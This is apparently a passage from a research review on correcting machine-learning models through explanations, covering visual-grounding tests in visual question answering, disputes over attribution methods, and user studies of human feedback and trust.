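On GQA-CP-large, two thirds of the correct answers were badly grounded. On the matching in-distribution test, badly grounded answers contributed 45.9 points of accuracy, so the shift in answers removes some shortcuts but leaves most of them in place. A method can therefore raise its score on these tests without improving grounding, or improve grounding with little change in its score, and both have happened.

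The rule is too strict for yes/no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. Reich and Schultz also report that, on open questions alone, UpDn scored 34.9% on GQA-CP-large, with 18.8 of those points still coming from badly grounded answers. Some of those answers may rest on good evidence that the annotation leaves out, so the true share of shortcuts is probably somewhat lower.

### Correcting the input instead of the explanation

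To get closer to an ideal test, Reich and Schultz built GQA-AUG, in which the answer changes whenever the relevant object does. Their models do not see pixels. An object detector first turns each photograph into a list of objects, with a name, attributes and a position for each, and the model receives this list in numerical form. That makes the image easy to edit:

1. Select questions whose answer is the name of an object in the image, such as "cat".
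2. Look up the object's category, here animals.
3. Replace the answer with up to ten other names from that category, such as "dog" and "bird", and leave the question as it is.
4. Edit the list of objects so that it supports each new answer.

This produced 156,000 new questions from about 16,000 original ones. A model that answers from the wording alone must give the same answer to every version of a question, so it can get at most one of them right.

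UpDn scored 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the edited ones. Three other trained models scored between 14% and 21% on the edited questions. A system with hand-written inference rules, which looks up the answer in the list, scored 81.2%. Few correct answers were now badly grounded (at most 6 points for any model), so accuracy on this test is some evidence of grounding.

Reich and Schultz suspected that training had not reliably rewarded the models for using the visual input. Suppose the detector mistakes a cat for a dog, and the label for the training question is "cat". A model that correctly reads the detector's list of objects answers "dog" and is penalized. If this happens often enough, the wording of the question predicts the label more reliably than the list does.

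The researchers retrained the models on corrected object lists, in which every object relevant to a question had its right name. The method, Information Infusion, comes from their earlier paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), which argues that grounding methods had been judged on visual input that often lacked the information needed to answer the questions. UpDn's accuracy on the edited questions rose from 16.3% to 64.4%, and the other three models reached between 59% and 64%. The training questions and answers did not change, so a shift in answer priors cannot explain the rise.

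This effect is far larger than any in the experiments on attributions, but infusion is a different kind of intervention. It uses the same sort of annotation, a record of which objects matter to a question, to repair the input data. It does not correct the model's explanation or add a loss that trains the model to use those objects.

The test also accounts for part of the gain, because the edited questions come with lists that support the answer, much like the corrected lists in training. On the original questions, where the detector's mistakes remain, UpDn improved only from 40.1% to 41.7%. The retrained model had learned to use an accurate description of an image, but it still depended on the detector to provide one.

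### Measuring what a model looks at

All of this work needs a method for finding which regions a model relies on, and the result can depend heavily on the method. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) searched for the regions whose removal most lowers a model's confidence in its answer and whose return most restores it. For two models of the LLaVA family, the rank correlation between these regions and the human maps in VQA-HAT was about −0.20. Taken at face value, this result means that the models tended to rely more on the parts of the image that people had found less useful.

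Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, disputes this. GLIMPSE combines attention weights with gradients, gives more weight to later layers, and averages over the words of the answer, giving the most weight to words that the model was confident about and that relate to the question. Its correlation with the human maps was +0.25. Shen argues that earlier work had viewed the models "through the wrong lens". But the figure comes from a different model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and possibly from different questions, so the rise from −0.20 to +0.25 could be due to the change of method, the change of model, or both.

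A cleaner comparison in the same paper applies several explanation methods to Qwen2.5-VL on the same questions:

| Explanation method | Rank correlation with human maps |
|---|---|
| An older mix of attention and gradients, all layers | −0.153 |
| Attention combined across layers | −0.010 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 |
| The older mix, last 12 layers only | 0.171 |
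| GLIMPSE | 0.250 |

The same model's measured agreement with people can therefore be negative, near zero or mildly positive, depending on the explanation tool. Even within GLIMPSE, removing the extra weight on later layers changed the agreement from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results, so some of the agreement may come from choosing an explanation because it looked human.

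Agreement with people isn't evidence of faithfulness, so Shen tested faithfulness separately by deleting the highlighted parts of the image. The regions GLIMPSE highlighted mattered more to the model's confidence than those highlighted by the other methods, and the regions people had marked mattered slightly more than GLIMPSE's. This result is better evidence than any of the correlations that the model and people use roughly the same parts of the image. There are exceptions. When asked what type of court a picture shows, people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines, and the model answered correctly. Training that model to match the human map would have taught it to rely less on good evidence.

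When a model answers questions about photographs, nobody knows its true reasons, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *GridVQA-X* by training two models whose reasons they had fixed in advance. The models have the same architecture and answer questions about grids of colored shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one training set, there are also red squares that are not to the left of the circle, so the model has to take position into account. In the other, every red square is to the left of the circle, so the model can always answer correctly by counting all the red squares in the grid.

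The second model did learn the shortcut. It answered every question correctly on data like its own, but only 49% on the first model's data. On the latter, its accuracy was as low as 8% for counting questions that combined two positions and had few objects in the grid, but still 100% for questions that didn't involve position. The first model was right almost every time.

Belsare and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods for models that combine images and text could distinguish the two models. MultiViz placed about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP placed 62% there for the model that reasoned about position and 69% for the model that used the shortcut, which made the shortcut model look better. EMAP, which estimates how much an answer depends on the interaction between image and text, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive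 power to this interaction, even on the data where that model failed.

Belsare and colleagues go too far when they also fault MultiSHAP for highlighting red squares in the wrong part of the grid, on the grounds that these have no effect on the answer. Moving one of those squares to the left of the circle would change the count, so a model that reasons properly has to use its position. The failure to distinguish the two models does not depend on this point. The evidence for it comes from simple artificial scenes and one architecture, and most of the methods are not the ones used to train HINT or VisFIS. Still, a person who saw only MultiViz's or MultiSHAP's heat maps could not have known which of the two models needed correcting.

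## Experiments in which people corrected a model

Stored annotations leave out the step in which a person finds a fault in a model's explanation and corrects it. Only a few experiments include this step, and most of those compare a model before and after the corrections. This comparison shows whether the feedback helped, but not whether the participants could have improved the model more by labelling extra examples.

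### Marking words that should not count

Ribeiro and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repair the newsgroup classifier that was right on only 57.3% of religious web pages. These workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each post, and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. They did not know about the web pages used for testing, so they could not tailor their choices to them.

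In the first of three rounds, ten workers marked words, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each worker without the words that worker had marked. Five workers then examined each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 more, and the last round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, although Ribeiro and colleagues show the rise only as a curve. Three people contributed to each final classifier, spending just under 11 minutes in total. All 250 descend from the first ten workers' choices, so they are not independent trials.

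The choice of posts also made a difference. A person has time for only a few explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that picks a varied set. It first gives each word *j* an importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the word's score in the explanation for post *i*. It then adds posts one at a time, always taking the one whose highlighted words contribute the most importance not yet covered. Once the set includes a post that highlights "Posting" and "Host", another post that highlights only those two words adds nothing. With posts chosen this way, the three workers removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 when the program picked posts at random, and the resulting classifiers did better on the web pages.

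This comparison shows that a varied selection of explanations helps, but not that explanations were necessary. No group marked words without seeing explanations, and someone reading only the raw posts might also have crossed out "Posting".

In 2021 Huihan Yao and colleagues let participants write out their reasoning, which a program turned into a training loss. In writing, a person can explain why a word is wrong or when it might be right, which crossing it out doesn't allow. For instance, they can specify that the name of a group should count only next to an insult. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Yao and colleagues worked with selected participants instead of crowd workers, and used the feedback to change both the training data and the training process. Yao's team tested BERT and RoBERTa, including on data from outside the training domain.

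*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source tool for word-level correction. A user sees a text with its influential words highlighted and clicks on a word to raise or lower its importance. The user can also adjust a word's importance in all texts at once, from a ranked list of words. XMD then retrains the model with a loss that pulls the attribution of a raised word towards 1 and that of a lowered word towards 0.

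The published accuracy figures for XMD come from simulated feedback. For sentiment classification, Lee and colleagues used stored human rationales in place of users' clicks. With one form of the loss, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.0% on film reviews from another dataset, from 89.0% to 94.4% on restaurant reviews and from 89.1% to 92.3% on product reviews. For hate speech, they used a fixed list of group names in place of user feedback. They tried six versions, which differed in the form of the loss and in which training examples they applied the list to. None improved accuracy on all three out-of-distribution datasets.

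In the live part of the study, two graduate students were timed as they each marked words in 50 texts. They took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and about 110 seconds when marking the relevant words from scratch. Lee and colleagues used these times to estimate how much accuracy a given amount of annotation would bring. They compared two ways of marking words and a model trained without marks, but they did not test the effect of having the students spend the same time labelling new texts.

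### A control group that only labelled

Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug, which offers explanations and adjustable word weights, with a version that had neither and only let people label messages. They recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience to sort messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used EluciDebug and 37 used the label-only version.

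On average, the EluciDebug group added 34.5 words to the classifier's vocabulary, removed 8.2, adjusted 18.3 weights and labelled 47 messages. The control group labelled 182 messages. The EluciDebug group's classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group's.

However, the control group's classifiers could use only ten words at a time, the ten that best separated the labelled messages. Kulesza and colleagues had set this limit to avoid overwhelming people with long explanations, after a preliminary test in which up to 50 automatically chosen words did no better than ten. The EluciDebug group could add as many words as they liked and ended up with about 36. Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt everyone's classifier with all the words in the messages that each participant had labelled, and the result reversed:

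| Vocabulary | EluciDebug group | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted during the experiment | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The second row uses only the participants' labels and ignores their changes to words. With the EluciDebug group's 47 labels, the model scored slightly higher using a full vocabulary and no word feedback (0.87) than using the vocabulary and weights that people had spent much of their half hour choosing (0.85). Kulesza and colleagues suggest that combining labels and word feedback may work best when labelling is quick, but they did not test word feedback with a full vocabulary.

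With the restricted vocabulary, each action by the EluciDebug group raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points, about twice as much as each action by the control group (0.16). But the EluciDebug group performed only about 108 actions in the half hour, or one every 17 seconds, while the control group labelled a message every 10 seconds. Per minute, the EluciDebug group therefore improved F1 only roughly a quarter faster than the control group.

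The remaining effect is an advantage when labels are scarce. After the same number of actions, the control group was never ahead, even with the full vocabulary. Since the full-vocabulary scores ignore changes to words, this suggests that people who saw explanations chose more useful messages to label. That might help someone who wants a new email folder to work after a few minutes, but labelling alone gave the better classifier for someone prepared to label 182 messages.

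The task favoured labels in one respect, because the classifier's main problem was that it had seen only ten messages, and more labels from the same newsgroups fix that. Kulesza and colleagues did not plant a shortcut or test the classifiers on other kinds of text, so their experiment doesn't show how labels would compare with corrections when the training data are misleading.

### Judging a model's internal features

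FIND provides evidence about misleading data. In this method, people look at word clouds that represent a neural network's features and switch some of those features off. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge each cloud, and a feature stayed on only if a majority chose the class that the feature supported in the network. With 30 features in each network and three networks per task, this took 900 judgements per task.

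A preliminary experiment tested whether these judgements contained useful information. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the 30 features by the workers' scores, then switched off the top, middle or bottom ten. On restaurant reviews, removing the top ten lowered macro F1 from 0.73 to 0.68 and removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.71, while removing the bottom ten raised it to 0.74. On product reviews in four categories, the same removals lowered it from 0.83 to 0.74, 0.79 and 0.82 respectively. Each version lost the same number of features, so the differences depend on how people had rated the ones removed. The comparison therefore serves much the same purpose as a random-cue control.

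The ranking worked less well with bidirectional LSTMs. On restaurant reviews, removing the middle ten features did more harm than removing the ten best. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not accurately show what those features responded to.

The main experiments used networks trained on data with known or suspected faults. The table gives macro F1 before and after the crowd's corrections.

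| Training data | Test data | Features switched off, of 30 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Religious web pages | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 6 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 6 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Similar biographies | 11.3 | 0.950 | 0.934 |
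| Abusive and harmless posts | Similar posts | 12 | 0.783 | 0.770 |

The corrections lowered accuracy slightly on every in-distribution test but raised it by much more on the web pages. The researchers had already removed the headers from the newsgroup posts, and the networks had instead learned the names of people such as Keith and Schneider. The clothing reviews had no such obvious fault. One of the features that workers rejected responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews by parents, and switching off features of this kind made little difference to accuracy on other data.

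For the last two tasks the aim was to reduce gender bias. One of the two measures compares false alarms in texts that mention men or women with the overall rate:

$$\text{FPED} = |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{men}}| + |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{women}}|$$

FPR is the share of negative examples that the network wrongly classifies as positive. FNED is the counterpart of FPED for positive examples wrongly classified as negative. The crowd's corrections lowered FPED from 0.250 to 0.163 and FNED from 0.338 to 0.149 on the biographies. On the abusive posts, they raised FPED from 0.232 to 0.303 and left FNED about the same.

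Many features in the abuse classifier responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women. The workers correctly judged these features relevant to abuse, so the features stayed on. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one annotator switch off every feature that involved gender words, whatever else it detected. This removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered FPED to 0.205, but macro F1 also fell, to 0.743. The researchers devised this stricter rule after seeing the crowd's results, so hindsight may explain some of its success.

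Two limits of FIND are that one feature can mix several patterns and that large networks have too many features to inspect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, address both with a method called SHIFT. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

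Here **x** is the list of activations at one point in the model. Each **v**<sub>*i*</sub> is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given text. The vector **b** is constant, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. A feature found this way tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as feminine pronouns. SHIFT then has four steps:

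1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with a large effect.
2. Have a person inspect each of these. The person sees the texts that activate the feature most and the words whose predicted probability changes most when the feature is removed.
3. Set the features that the person considers irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data.

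Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that used biographies to tell professors from nurses. It was built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could fit all the labels using gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Step 1 left 67 features, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant.

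The table gives accuracy in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed with the help of balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
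| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them automatically using labels for the balanced data. Retraining the classifier on the biased data afterwards improved it without bringing back the gender shortcut.

The correction took little human work, but the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the shortcut. In a separate test, crowd workers rated the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The most influential features for this task averaged 81.5, while the most influential neurons averaged 36.0. Outsiders could probably make sense of the features, then, but Marks and colleagues did not test whether they would remove the same ones. In FIND, crowd workers who were asked to ignore gender still kept features that mixed gender with the task.

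SHIFT also needs sparse autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of computation to train. For Pythia-70M, the part of the activations that the autoencoders did not capture, **ε**, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation, and people inspecting the features would miss a shortcut in that part. A recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), presents SHIFT as a way for people to remove unwanted correlations from a model but adds no new trials with participants.

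### Corrections in visual question answering

Researchers have tested live correction much less in VQA than in text classification. In one approach, people give feedback on the wording of questions instead of on regions of the image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that keep the meaning of an input but change the model's prediction. If a model answers "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" and "green" to "Which colour is the banana?" for the same picture, at least one answer must be wrong, and people can tell this without labelling the picture.

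A program generalises these cases into rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" at the start of a question. People then check whether each rule preserves the meaning, and the researchers apply the approved rules to the training data and retrain the model. The approved rules act like CAIPI's counterexamples.

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules* reports that its adversarial rules caused four times as many mistakes as the faults that human experts found themselves. Retraining significantly reduced these mistakes while accuracy stayed the same. The tests covered reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and VQA.

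This correction is useful, but it does not address language priors. A model that answers "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour gives the same answer however the question is reworded, so no rule of this kind would reveal that it is not using the picture. The rules also differ from attributions because they show where the model fails but not what it relied on.

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, let people correct a model's attention over an image. Participants saw a picture, a question and the model's attention map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. After seeing the answer, they drew a new map, trying to correct the answer if it was wrong or to make the model change it if it was right. The model multiplied its image features by this map, strengthening the parts they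 had highlighted and weakening the rest, and answered again.

Alipour and colleagues did not retrain the model, so the new map affected only that one answer. They measured how well people predicted whether the model would be right, but did not report how often a new map turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The study had 90 participants in six groups of 15, who completed more than 10,000 trials. One group saw no explanations, one edited attention maps, and the others saw attention maps or other explanations that they could not edit. Overall, people who saw explanations predicted the model's success better than people who saw none, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions the model got wrong. The group that edited maps was more confident than the other groups but did not predict better than the group that only viewed the maps. Alipour and colleagues suggest that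 one round of editing may be too little, and that a map does not show how the model used the question.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded this study through its Explainable AI programme. Another team in the programme, which included several of the researchers behind HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning, reviewed its own work in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021). They report that simply showing people explanations had limited, though mostly positive, effects, and argue that explanations become considerably more useful when people can edit them.

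Their own experiment gave little support for this. The task was to recognise a new type of object, such as an aircraft, from a single example. Crowd workers saw five of the classifier's features and chose the one that should count most strongly against the new type. Their choices improved the classifier 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choices. But the wrong choices reduced performance so much that F1 rose by only 0.006 on average.

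Ferguson and colleagues had more success when people judged what a system was about to do. A navigation program proposed five routes for a written instruction, and a person picked the one that followed it best. The score for following instructions rose from 60.2% when the program chose the route to 69.0% when a person did. Perfect choices would have given 84.6%. The person's choice improved the program's immediate behaviour but, like the edited attention maps, did not change the underlying model.

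The retrospective also attributes HINT's gain on VQA-CP to better visual grounding, although Shrestha and colleagues had produced the same gain with random regions a year earlier. None of these studies shows that people made a VQA model more accurate on new questions by viewing and correcting its attributions.

### What the comparisons leave open

The experiments differ more in their comparison conditions than in their methods:

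| Study | Who gave the feedback | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | Ten crowd workers, then five for each classifier in later rounds | Posts chosen at random instead of for variety |
| Kulesza and colleagues | 40 people | 37 people who gave only labels |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Ten crowd workers for each feature | Other sets of ten features, in the preliminary experiment only |
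| Lee and colleagues | Stored annotations; two students for timing | No marks; marking words from scratch |
| *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules* | People who approved rules | Experts searching for faults |
| Alipour and colleagues | 15 people who edited maps | Other explanations, or none |
| Marks and colleagues | The researchers | Features chosen with balanced labels; training on balanced labels |

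The study by Kulesza and colleagues is the only one in the table that included a group who spent the same time providing only labels. In that study, the advantage of corrections over labels depended on a restricted vocabulary. This result does not carry over directly to the experiments with shortcuts, because more labels from the same source would leave the shortcut in place.

A fairer comparison in those cases would be with a model trained on a small number of labels for data in which the shortcut fails. Marks and colleagues come closest to this by training a classifier on balanced labels. It matched the classifier corrected with SHIFT and retrained on average (93.0% against 93.1%) and did slightly better on the worst group (91.9% against 89.0%). SHIFT needed no balanced labels, which is an advantage if nobody can find male nurses and female professors to include or if nobody has yet noticed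 that gender is the problem.

Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried this alternative for the newsgroup classifiers. The 11 minutes that three crowd workers spent removing words would be enough to label about 65 messages at the pace of the control group in the hockey and baseball study. Web pages may take longer to read, so the workers might label only a few dozen, but these pages would contain no names of newsgroup posters for the classifier to learn from. A small experiment could test whether the labelled pages would improve the classifier more than deleting words did.

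## What people are able and willing to correct

People make mistakes that a perfect simulated user would not, and they want to change things the interface may not allow. Giving feedback can also change what they think of the system.

### Feedback without restrictions

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) asked 13 students without a computer science background to help improve an email sorter. The 122 messages came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had filed them in four folders. Each student worked with pens and printouts and could suggest any change. The students saw three kinds of explanation for 15 minutes each: the rule used to choose the folder, lists of words that counted for and against that folder, and a similar message from the training data.

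The researchers sorted the students' 331 criticisms and suggestions by type:

| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% |
| Change the importance of a word | 12% |
| Extract something else from the text, such as a web address | 10% |
| Combine features, such as a first and last name | 5% |
| Use relations, such as which message this one replies to | 4% |
| Other | 16% |

An interface would have to let people add, remove and reweight words to cover about two thirds of this feedback. Many suggestions relied on knowledge that the classifier lacked, such as who ran Enron. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use about half of the suggestions without substantial new research.

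The students disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time, rightly in 22% of all cases and wrongly in 6%, so about one in five of their corrections was a mistake. A correction counted as a mistake if it differed from the owner's filing, and the owner knew things about the messages that an outsider could not. With the students' corrections, accuracy was 71% to 72% for all three kinds of explanation. The rule-based classifier had scored 75% on the full set of messages without corrections.

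Some complaints arose from the display rather than the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword linking a message to a similar one. The classifier had used all the words, but the explanation highlighted only the strongest ones that the two messages shared. A system that acted on this complaint as stated would have tried to correct a fault the classifier did not have.

Stumpf and colleagues then built the students' word suggestions into a naive Bayes classifier. It ignored words a student had rejected and had to give positive weight to words the student had called important. On 371 other messages, it did worse than the same classifier trained only on the students' folder corrections, by about 5% with suggestions made in response to word lists and about 3% with suggestions made in response to similar messages. The word lists led to a worse classifier for ten of the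 13 students.

Much of the advice was redundant. For example, students proposed "enron" for the folder of Enron news, but the classifier had already learned that association. Other suggestions forced the classifier's weights to poor values. Changing how strictly the classifier applied the advice had little effect on accuracy. The test used feedback on no more than 11 messages, so it is weak evidence of what a longer session would achieve.

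### Judging one word at a time

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied how people decide whether a program should use a word. They showed 100 crowd workers 56 words each and asked whether each word would help a program tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each word came with a made-up score, presented as a prediction of how well the program would do with and without it. The score for "amazing", for instance, indicated that the word would make the program much worse.

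They fitted the workers' answers with

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{relevant}) = -1.30 + 1.06\,\Delta S + 3.46\,|P| - 0.62\,\Delta S\,|P|$$

where Δ*S* is the advantage that the scores gave to keeping the word, and |*P*| is how strongly positive or negative the word is in a standard dictionary of sentiment. Both are on normalised scales. The word's meaning had about three times as much influence as the score. The last term means that people paid less attention to the score when the word's meaning was strong. They took longer to answer when the two conflicted.

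The average worker needed 13.6 minutes, or about 15 seconds per word including the instructions. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people who gave only labels sorted a message every ten seconds. The tasks differ, but judging a word is evidently not always quicker than labelling a text.

In a second experiment, 25 people with some training in machine learning edited real classifiers. Each classifier learned from 400 reviews, and the scores participants saw came from a development set of 100 other reviews. After every decision to remove a word, the system retrained the classifier and updated the scores. Over the 56 decisions, average F1 on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 test reviews not used for feedback, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant, but the improvement participants had seen did not carry over to new reviews.

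The scores were poor guidance. For a typical word they differed by four or five points of F1, which is implausibly large for one feature among about 6,460. Much of the difference was probably noise, because there were only 100 development reviews. Participants did not follow the scores closely. They removed 28.3 words on average, and their choices agreed with the scores for 14.2 of those words. Removing the same number at random would have produced agreement on about 13.

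The test used in-distribution data, so it does not show whether such decisions help remove shortcuts. Trusting a word's meaning over the score is more useful when the data are misleading, as with "Posting" in the newsgroup posts.

People can also make mistakes when they judge a word by its meaning. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. Someone who sees the word highlighted as evidence of praise is likely to remove it, which loses a useful feature. People can also make the opposite mistake and keep a shortcut because it sounds relevant.

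### How explanations change the feedback

To find out whether seeing explanations leads to better feedback, researchers need a group that gives the same kind of feedback without seeing them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) included such a group. It reports two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers, in which a naive Bayes classifier labeled emails as being about hockey or baseball. The first experiment used a weak classifier trained on 16 messages (76.5% accurate), and the second used a strong one trained on 200 (94.4%).

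Participants reviewed 20 messages. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its label, and a third named the three words it should use. The researchers applied the feedback only after the experiment ended.

The words people named raised the weak classifier's accuracy to 86.2%, and the labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing explanations changed the resulting accuracy by less than 0.2 points for either kind of feedback. People who know something about sport can name useful words without seeing the classifier's choices. But they would probably not guess that a classifier relies on "Posting", so explanations may matter more when the fault is a shortcut.

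Seeing the explanations influenced which words people chose. Of the words named by people who saw explanations, 28% were among the weak classifier's top three words, compared with 21% for people who did not. With the strong classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. This could be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, or the highlights may have reminded people of good words.

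Anchoring is a particular concern when the system asks for approval. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes explainable active learning, in which the annotator confirms or rejects a prediction shown with its explanation. Ghai, Liao and colleagues tested this procedure in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) and identified anchored judgements and mental workload as problems. People's responses to explanations also depended on their task knowledge, experience with AI and need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. An average over all annotators can therefore hide the fact that explanations help some groups and hinder others.

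Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people became worse at detecting a model's flaws when they were shown all of its internals, probably because there was too much to take in. The most complete explanations of a model may therefore be hard to correct.

### Trust before any correction

Explanations affect trust even when people cannot correct anything. Teso and Kersting surveyed 17 students who had watched three sessions of a classifier learning a simple rule about small images. The images, predictions and labels were the same in each session. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the classifier had learned the right rule. The share was 65% when the explanations gradually came to highlight the pixels that mattered, and 12% when they never did.

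These percentages correspond to only six, eleven and two students. They suggest that people treat explanations as evidence of what a model has learned, which they must do to find its faults. But the students, like the crowd workers who rated HINT's heat maps, could judge only whether the explanations were plausible.

### Does giving feedback raise or lower trust?

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of the weak classifier made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effects. The table shows the percentage who agreed that they would be frustrated if they had to use it:

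| | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Explanations | 73 | 62 | 48 |

People who saw explanations and could name words were about as frustrated as people who had neither, so feedback offset the frustration that explanations caused. But the interaction between feedback and explanations was not significant, so the experiment does not show that feedback helps more when people see explanations. With the strong classifier, neither affected frustration. Asking people to name words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust, compared with doing neither.

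Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found the opposite in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). They showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections after every 30 photographs. The other group only said whether the boxes were right. The researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance, so that accuracy either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

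The people who corrected the system's boxes around faces trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it appeared to improve. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes it more memorable. These people were correcting the system's answers rather than its reasons for them.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, people who named words also thought the classifier was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. So in both studies, detailed feedback seems to have drawn attention to mistakes. The studies differ on trust, which the two research groups measured at different points.

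Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the classifier would incorporate their feedback after the 20 messages, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's email. Participants could reasonably have answered with the corrected version in mind, which none of them ever saw fail. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system "performs reliably" after participants had watched it make new mistakes in two rounds that supposedly followed an update. People may trust a system they believe they have just fixed, but lose that trust when they see it still making mistakes.

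Follow-up experiments give some support to this explanation. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) first separated correcting boxes from believing that the system was learning. Among 107 participants, neither had a significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy, but people who corrected boxes gave more negative ratings of how the system had changed. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that correcting lowered trust. Two of the four groups were participants from the 2020 study, so even the result on ratings of change is not an independent replication.

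In the other two experiments, participants saw passages from history and computer science textbooks and the five words that had most influenced each prediction. The 144 crowd workers and 94 students either gave no feedback, corrected the label and rated the words, or did both and edited the list of words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In every group, people thought the system improved over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

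Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the face experiments to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, but choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so editing them may feel more like shaping the system than correcting its mistakes. However, only participants in the text experiments saw explanations, and the researchers did not vary subjectivity separately.

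Subjectivity also cannot explain why feedback raised trust in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak classifier but not in the textbook classifier, because both studies asked people to choose words in short texts. One difference is that the textbook participants saw the supposed effect of their feedback. An experiment could test whether this matters by asking half of the participants about trust before they see the updated model and half afterwards.

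Correcting a system may have benefits other than trust. *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019) reports that people understood a system's reasoning better after correcting it, but repeated use without feedback brought no significant improvement.

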